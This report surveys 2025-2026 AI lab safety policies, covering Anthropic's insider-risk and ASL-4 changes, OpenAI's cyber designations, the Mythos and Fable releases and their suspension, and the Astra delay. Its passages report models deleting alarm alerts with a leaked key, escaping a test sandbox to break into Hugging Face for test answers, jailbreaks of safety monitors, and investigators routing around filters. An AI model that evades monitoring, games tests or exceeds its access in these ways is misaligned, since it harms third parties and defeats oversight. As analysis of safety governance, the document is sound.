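Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3. Anthropic described the update as a "minor revision" to a footnote.

| | Before 14 May | From 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk to be mitigated | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders excluded | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders |
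| Basic insider | Not defined | Has no access, lasting or temporary, to systems that process model weights |
| Sophisticated insider | Not defined | Has lasting access to those systems, or can request temporary access |

The main text stayed the same and still listed employees among the attackers that the standard covered.

The new category's name, "sophisticated," is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. A junior engineer who can request an hour on the right system counts as sophisticated, while a brilliant hacker in the finance department without such access counts as basic. Anthropic had previously excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state, but the new wording excluded everyone whose job gave them a realistic opportunity to take the weights. The policy does not give the number of people in that group.

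Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. Its biological threat analysis focused on large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore added little to the risk. Anthropic's lower threshold for automated AI research also required ASL-3 security. The main danger there was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which does not depend on theft.

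The biological argument has some force, because an employee who steals a model for money would probably sell it to a competitor, who has no obvious reason to pass it on to would-be terrorists. But a thief can make any number of copies, and if somebody publishes the weights, large numbers of people will permanently have an unprotected model. In its ASL-3 report, published eight days later, Anthropic treated stolen weights as a direct route to the misuse it feared.

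The research argument is weaker because a rival that stole a model able to do an entry-level researcher's work could use it to speed up its own research, with whatever safeguards it chose.

Excluding these insiders also makes it harder to keep the promise about outsiders. A criminal gang, which the standard still covered, may well begin by taking over the laptop or account of an employee with access. Two-person authorisation helps against both this kind of attack and a dishonest employee. Anthropic had a control aimed at the insiders it had excluded, but it no longer promised adequate protection against them.

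### Whether Anthropic could have met the earlier wording

"Most insider risk" could mean that most employees would be unable to steal the weights, a standard Anthropic could probably have met just by giving few people access. But the old footnote excluded only the most capable agents of foreign states, which implies that the standard covered a trusted engineer who decided to steal the model for profit. Such a person is much harder to stop if their work requires access to the weights.

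Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of risk-threshold policies in 2023 and later worked on Anthropic's, has said that some colleagues believed even technically skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. He considered that unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, and Karnofsky believed Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without the limits on outbound data.

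So Anthropic could have met the old wording on a lenient reading, but probably not on a strict one. The company published no assessment against that wording. Its ASL-3 report also doesn't say when it concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and the security requirement applied from that date. If the date was before 14 May, Anthropic needed either security that met the old wording or interim measures that gave the same assurance. It may have had one or the other. The timing does not prove a violation, but it gives reason to suspect one, because a company confident of meeting a standard has little need to loosen it in the week before it applies.

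Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy in public, publishing a marked-up comparison and a written explanation, and few companies do as much. The procedure did not require Anthropic to say whether it could meet the old standard when it adopted the new one. Outsiders would most want to know this about a change made so late.

### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

The new definition caused another argument in November 2025. Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to large technology companies, some of which build competing models. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the weights can be no safer than those data centres. He noted that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and argued that such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get physical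 access to the machines running Claude if it had an executive's support.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. He later told Habryka that the May amendment dealt with the concern. Karnofsky also considered the scenario out of scope, because he counted people with authorised access at a partner company as insiders.

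Habryka found this reading very unnatural. Most people he asked took "insider" to mean someone who worked for Anthropic. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which could include anyone able to log in to the same machines. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves and, even after asking around, was not sure why the footnote was worded that way.

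The practical danger was probably small. Habryka himself estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year, and thought Anthropic's security promises were unrealistically ambitious. Karnofsky's main concern at this level of ability was individual terrorists and small groups, who do not run data centres. Still, six months after the amendment, one of the people responsible for the policy could not explain the wording that determined who it covered. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer version.

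### What the security work displaced

Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic build up its security staff and focus on protecting the weights, but he is less sure that this was the best use of the effort. Much of it went into a few measures that the company thought especially promising, above all the limits on outbound data, which he calls a reasonable but debatable bet. He worries that, as a result, Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

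He wanted the policy rewritten and accepts some of the blame for the emphasis on weights, but his account is still plausible. People working to meet a written standard concentrate on what it names, and ASL-3 named the theft of weights. General security improvements would also have made theft harder, since most thefts begin with an ordinary break-in, but it is harder for a company to use them to show that it has met a particular requirement.

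### The promise to define ASL-4

A separate complaint concerned ASL-4, the next level up. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". More precisely, before it first trained an ASL-3 model, it would define the dangerous abilities that called for ASL-4 and the tests that would give warning of them. The purpose was to always have rules for the next model before building it.

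On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company's current policy did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and referred him to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards rather than categories of model. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the warning tests, which the policy still lacked.

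Both were partly right. The policy contained higher thresholds for weapons and for AI research, and it said that ASL-4 security would have to protect the weights from states. But it did not set out the detailed safeguards or the tests. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic assessed the model and concluded that it did not need ASL-4.

The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 is harder to accept, because Anthropic's changelog lists the decision to drop the promise under version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before Opus 4 was released. Anthropic explained that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, so defining each level's tests in advance would add needless complexity. The company would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on Anthropic's policy updates page mentions this new commitment but not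 the one it replaced.

Anthropic therefore did not break the policy in force when it released Opus 4. It had withdrawn the promise shortly before the promise would have applied, and readers could learn this only by opening the policy document itself. The reason it gave is a sensible argument for writing separate tests for each threshold, since a model may become dangerous in biology long before it can automate research. It does not explain why Anthropic no longer had to write those tests in advance. The company removed its commitment to the higher security levels altogether in 2026.

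## Restricting access to models with strong hacking abilities

Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both attacking and repairing it. A consultant testing a bank's defences asks a model for much the same help as a criminal trying to rob the bank, and the wording of their requests doesn't show which of them has permission. Vaccine research raises a similar problem in biology, but relatively few people work with dangerous pathogens. Security professionals are a large group who use hacking techniques every day, so a developer that refuses to help with these techniques also refuses many people who defend against attacks.

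OpenAI and Anthropic therefore began to screen users as well as requests. Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users abilities that it blocks for the public. Suppose 1,000 customers ask a model for help breaking into computer systems, and one of them is a criminal. A filter that recognised every such request would flag all 1,000 customers. To tell the criminal from the rest, the company has to know something about the person asking.

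### OpenAI's first High designation in cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first model to get that designation. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High as the ability to remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks.

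OpenAI studied past attacks that had done severe harm by either route and concluded that they all required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. The company matched a test to each skill. It considered passing all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient, because none of them closely resembles an attack on a well-defended network. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of the tests.

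| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Finding and exploiting flaws | Same as its successor | Same as its predecessor |
| CVE-Bench, 34 web application challenges | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, 15 simulated networks | Complete attacks | 8 solved | 12 solved |
| Irregular's network attack challenges | Moving through a network | 68% | 86% |
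| Irregular's vulnerability challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular's evasion challenges | Avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |

OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached the High level because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, the new model scored only three percentage points higher, or about three more successes in 102 attempts (three at each of 34 challenges).

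The improvement on the simulated networks was larger, although a model needed to succeed only once in 16 tries to pass a scenario. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key that OpenAI had left in a log file by mistake, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model tried similar tricks and failed.

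GPT-5.3-Codex's results were less striking in tests by Irregular, a security company. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier general-purpose model, matched or beat it in all three categories, scoring 100%, 80% and 53%. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in a separate Irregular test of multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but said it chose the designation because it could not rule this out. The case rests heavily on one in-house test, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also used the model to find previously unknown bugs in real software, and the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. A precaution was reasonable on that evidence, especially since OpenAI had spent months preparing the safeguards.

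### How OpenAI sorted its users

OpenAI divided requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning for weaknesses. Harmful actions, which OpenAI prohibited for everyone, include stealing passwords or data from other people's systems.

Anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced abilities by default. Customers who often used the high-risk functions had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, or lose access to those functions. Members of the programme could use the model for work such as authorised penetration tests and analysing malicious software. OpenAI continued to monitor members and could remove those who repeatedly sought help with harmful actions.

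OpenAI also reused the two-stage monitoring it had built for biology. The second monitor had to separate harmful and high-risk content from everything else. On deliberately difficult examples, it caught 88.8% of the model's answers that it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct, which meant about three false alarms for each correct flag. For the equivalent biology monitor, 64.7% of flags were correct. The two test sets differ, but a gap like this is to be expected because attack and defence look so alike in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged that false alarms could slow its search for real attackers.

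In 1,375 hours, testers found six universal jailbreaks of the second monitor and 14 partial ones. A separate effort of 2,151 hours found 132 confirmed cases of prohibited content that the monitor had missed. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests when the institute could try each one up to 200 times.

The need for so many tries partly supports OpenAI's argument that account monitoring would catch attackers whom the filter missed. If every request were equally hard and every try independent, a 77.8% success rate over 200 tries would mean that a single try worked about 0.75% of the time. An attacker would fail more than 100 times for each success, and each failure could alert the company. But someone with many accounts could spread out the failures, and OpenAI listed banned users returning under new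 identities as one of the remaining risks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex before fixing all of these weaknesses. It wrote that the jailbreaks from its own campaign were "not blocking and will be remediated", citing the other layers of protection. Before launching ChatGPT agent, it had fixed all seven universal attacks found by the same institute. The testing for GPT-5.3-Codex mostly used earlier models and concentrated on one monitor, so it does not show how easy the whole system is to defeat. Still, OpenAI appears to have accepted more known weaknesses in its first High release for hacking than in its first for biology.

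Goldman reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users the model immediately but delayed full access through its programming interface, which lets other software use the model automatically. The delay makes sense as a precaution against hacking, because a program can send requests to thousands of targets much faster than a person can type them.

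### The complaint under California law

OpenAI's framework also covers the use of models inside the company, where a model with strong hacking abilities might get around the controls meant to contain it. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against behaviour such as deception and the sabotage of safety research. Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without these safeguards.

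Breaking such a promise could now be illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Violations could cost a company millions of dollars, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when strong hacking abilities occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified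 the rule before the release.

The timing weakens OpenAI's position. The company said it had only "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and it resolved the ambiguity in its own favour in the document that accompanied the first model the rule applied to. Anthropic's late change to its security standard in 2025 was open to a similar objection, but Anthropic at least amended its policy first, whereas OpenAI explained what it had meant and promised to rewrite the framework later.

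Even on its own reading, OpenAI applied different standards of proof to hacking and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it admitted that it had no robust test, relied on indirect tests and expert judgment, and concluded that the model did not have the ability. Yet the same system card reports that the model showed improved "long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks. If OpenAI had taken the same precautionary approach to autonomy, it would have triggered the safeguards.

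The practical danger was probably smaller than the legal one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, rarely saw the model deceive anyone, although it scored the model's ability to sabotage AI research when told to at 0.88 out of 1. GPT-5.2-Codex had scored 0.66. OpenAI was also monitoring its staff's use of the model and had seen little sign of misbehaviour. But it reviewed this use after the event, and conceded that this would not be adequate protection if the safeguards were required.

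California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it whenever necessary. In August, OpenAI called for a stronger version of SB 53, after lobbying against the bill the year before, according to Fortune (2026).

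### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. In a few weeks of use, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

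Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at turning flaws into attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of bugs in the Firefox browser into attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic made this task a formal test, Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two bugs, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

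Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could attack a small company's network from start to finish if the defences were weak. It completed a simulated corporate network attack that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. It could not complete a simulation involving industrial control systems, or find a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox (an isolated environment for running software). The testers thought it might have done better if allowed more computing power.

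Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its decision against general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 3.0 of the policy has thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking. Earlier versions mentioned hacking as under review, but version 3.0 dropped the mention without explanation, as Williams and Freund point out. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think hacking unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers.

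Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview was the strongest restriction that any of the three developers had placed on a finished model up to then. The company made the decision at its own discretion, and no threshold in its policy played a part. Version 3.0 of that policy took effect on 24 February, the same day that Anthropic first gave its staff access to an early version of the model. The new policy did not mention the risk that led the company to withhold the model six weeks later.

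This is to Anthropic's credit, but relying on a company's discretion as a safeguard has drawbacks. Anthropic had not committed in advance to any standard the model had to meet before a wider release, so outsiders had no standard to hold it to. A company under more financial pressure could have made the opposite choice without breaking a rule. OpenAI's framework at least required safeguards when a model's hacking abilities reached a defined level, even if that level was hard to measure.

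### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. It launched with 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

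Anthropic reasoned that defenders should get a head start because other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and some of those developers would be less careful about who used their models. Once a partner repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, whether or not they have access to the model. The head start helps less where updates arrive slowly, and a published repair can show attackers what to look for in systems without the update.

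The partners used the model with filters that monitored requests but did not block them. Anthropic did this so that defenders could work freely, but it left the choice of partners as the main protection against misuse. Choosing each partner individually became harder as the programme grew. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. In October, Anthropic introduced an expanded verification programme that security teams could apply to, with three levels of access.

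OpenAI had started with an application process. Identity checks can cover many more people than personal invitations, including independent researchers whom a large company might overlook. They are also weaker, because a company can verify someone's name and still know little about what that person intends to do. Starting with a small group made more sense for Mythos Preview, which was considerably more dangerous than GPT-5.3-Codex, but a company cannot hand-pick every defender who needs such a model.

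### The risk discussion that may have been late

Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the risks if it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. If Anthropic used such a model only internally, and determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had to publish the discussion within 30 days of that determination.

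Anthropic published its risk discussion on 7 April, when it announced Mythos Preview. By then, staff had been using the model for six weeks and many of the launch partners for several weeks. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company probably broke the rule on public deployment. Anthropic seemed to treat its limited release in April as one that required a discussion. The post finds no principled reason to treat the earlier release to the launch partners differently, especially since those companies run much of the internet.

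The policy did not define public deployment, and Anthropic was inconsistent about whether the model had been publicly deployed. The system card cites the duty that applies when the company releases a model, but one of its footnotes states that "the model has not been released". If the footnote is correct, the duty did not yet apply and Anthropic published before it had to.

The post's author is less sure about the rule on internal use, because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy didn't say when it had to make one. A company could therefore delay the deadline indefinitely by not deciding. The author thinks the dispute matters little for the risk of catastrophe, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. That seems right about the few weeks in question, but the policy now relied on published risk assessments instead of a promise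 to pause, so a gap in the publication rules was more serious than it would have been a year earlier.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a comparable or somewhat stronger model with filters for hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model without the hacking filters, and at first only members of Project Glasswing could use it.

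As with biology, the classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got past them would usually reach only harmless material. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

Early test results were good. With the classifiers blocking its answers, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's offensive hacking tests, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. An outside partner sent it harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and it complied with none of them. Bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short period of testing,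 which suggests the bounty result partly reflected who took part.

Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including those with hacking requests. That average is a poor measure of how often the filters affected security professionals or biologists. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to security professionals, but restricted who could use it.

### Why the government suspended Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed the order, and describes it as the first known use of US export controls in this way.

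The order did not explain the security concern in detail. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

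Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called this a narrow jailbreak and warned that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic's later tests supported the claim that the jailbreak was narrow. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

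Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it and the government also disagreed about what safeguards are for. Developers had built their filters to stop universal jailbreaks and expected people to find narrow ones. The government treated a narrow jailbreak as grounds for removing a product from the market. No policy or law specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before anyone was required to act.

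Politics may have contributed. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or simply held extreme views on national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, blamed the company's marketing, arguing that a firm that repeatedly describes its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

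### What Anthropic changed to restore access

The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also interrupted more harmless programming work. By the company's account, the method had unlocked only routine defensive tasks, so the change made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary programmers without taking much away from attackers. It may still have been a sensible concession to get the model back.

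Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion. With a shared scale, the two sides could have argued about something more specific than whether the safeguards had failed.

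Anthropic decided when its hacking safeguards were good enough for a public release, and three days later the government overruled it using a law written for other purposes. Anthropic's policy thresholds played no part in these decisions. The company said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's request

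OpenAI's next major release also began with restrictions. The most powerful of its new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had improved most in cybersecurity, particularly at finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex had already received OpenAI's High designation for cybersecurity in February, although some accounts call Sol the first model to receive it.

OpenAI confirmed that it had shown the model to the US government before launch and, "at their request", was starting with a small group of trusted partners. It told the government who the partners were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, another DeepLearning.AI article, puts their number at around 20 and describes them as government-approved, which implies more official control than OpenAI's wording does.

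OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary. An executive order in early June had told agencies to set up a way for developers to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the order against Anthropic, and could see what might happen if it refused. It said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", and had agreed because this seemed the quickest way to a broad release.

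Quartz (2026) reported that federal agencies evaluated the model during the preview. The administration then cleared it, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the government and the companies as negotiating access to powerful models case by case. OpenAI released Sol and two smaller models to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began. It had already strengthened its protections against hacking before the preview, so the delay was due to the government's request rather than unfinished safeguards.

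## OpenAI's delay of Astra and its release at the Critical level

OpenAI spent much of July and August 2026 holding back parts of its research, including work on its next major model, Astra. On 3 September it released Astra as the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. Two events led to the slowdown. In July, other OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. The company discussed the two events together in public, but each led OpenAI to stop different work, and only the August finding concerned a threshold.

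### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems built from real software flaws. It wanted to know the most the models could do, so staff had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and left off the filters that protect the public product. The test environment had no direct internet connection. The models could only reach an internal server that kept copies of software packages for them to install.

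OpenAI (2026) described what happened next in an account published in July and updated twice. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the package server's software and used it to get into the wider research network. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took solutions from its production database. OpenAI said the models had become fixated on solving the test and went to extreme lengths to do it.

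The break-in began on 11 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another article from DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face shut the intruders out two days later and reported the attack to law enforcement. It published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the models were its own.

The models that attacked Hugging Face had been running without safety filters. To investigate, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried commercial AI models, but those models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own machines.

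On 28 July OpenAI said that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that it had deactivated the model and encrypted its weights. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. This is more reassuring about customers' use of the models than about development, because a developer has to switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do. It then depends on isolating the model and watching it closely, and in July the isolation had failed.

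### What Critical means in cybersecurity

OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- **Finding and exploiting unknown flaws.** With suitable tools but no human help, the model can develop working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for many critical systems that are hardened against attack. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's developer does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one with strong defences.
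- **Planning and carrying out whole attacks.** Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and execute it from start to finish.

A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, because filters on a public product cannot prevent an attack that starts inside the company. The framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the systems that such a model might attack, along with military and industrial systems.

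When Astra's results arrived, OpenAI had still not specified Critical safeguards in its framework, which called for a halt to development until the company did so. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the company had yet to work out how it would respond to Critical abilities. Mowshowitz took a stricter view in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, where he read Critical as meaning "do not train further", and ideally going back to an earlier version of the model or, if necessary, deleting it.

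Some safety experts thought that OpenAI's models had already met the definition in July, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The models had found and used zero-day flaws without human help, as the first condition describes. The incident arguably fits the second condition better, because the models planned and completed an attack on another company while pursuing a much more general goal. But one successful attack does not show that a model can break into many critical systems, and it is debatable whether the systems they breached were hardened.

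OpenAI kept Sol's rating at High and called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently never rated the prototype Critical. In its August and September announcements, OpenAI did not explain why the July attack fell short of the second condition. The prototype's rating mattered even though OpenAI never meant to sell it, because the Critical rules also apply to models that stay inside the company.

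### What stopped, and for how long

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company soon restored a more limited way to run code and then reviewed each workload separately.

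OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, which interrupted some of Astra's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The tasks often require the model to run programs and use a network, so a model with strong hacking abilities may be able to use them during training. OpenAI wanted time to isolate its training systems better, extend its monitoring and strengthen its alignment training, which teaches models to act as their developers intend.

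OpenAI did not give dates for the pause. If the pause began on 21 July, when the company confirmed its role in the attack, it would have ended on 4 August, before the finding about Astra. The slowdown was under way by then. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, telling a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

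OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better protection of the weights, and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

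On 18 August, many workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold until 28 August, when the company restarted it. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released the model two days later.

| What stopped | Main reason | How long |
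|---|---|---|
| Advanced models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Hugging Face incident | Limited use resumed fairly quickly, the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Internal Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Threshold finding | From 7 August until each workload complied |
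| Largest reinforcement learning run | Both events and concerns about alignment | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not stated separately | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Astra's release | Threshold finding | Until 3 September |

The two-week training pause, which drew the most attention, is poor evidence that a threshold can stop training. In August, OpenAI cited both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but in September it specifically described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) correctly pointed out that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. However, the stoppage that resulted from the threshold was the one affecting internal Astra work.

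The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to one cause. OpenAI said it was waiting for a safer training environment and more evidence of alignment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they behaved in ways their developers did not intend. Both the incident and the Astra results made these problems more urgent. The larger runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so it could finish the version it released in September without them. OpenAI called the largest run "planned" in August and said in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the hold.

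It is also uncertain how long OpenAI delayed the release. Astra came out 27 days after the finding, but OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand and would have needed some of that time for ordinary testing.

### The evidence that Astra had reached the threshold

OpenAI's August designation of Astra was precautionary, but by 1 September the company had said it believed the model met the threshold. This was a much stronger claim about a model's capabilities than OpenAI's first High designations in biology and cybersecurity, which the company had made without definitive evidence.

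Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and wrote far less text. During the test, it also discovered two previously unknown ("zero-day") flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers.

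Experts then assessed Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, opening a file was enough for the attack to escape the browser's isolation and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, the attack gave an ordinary user full control.

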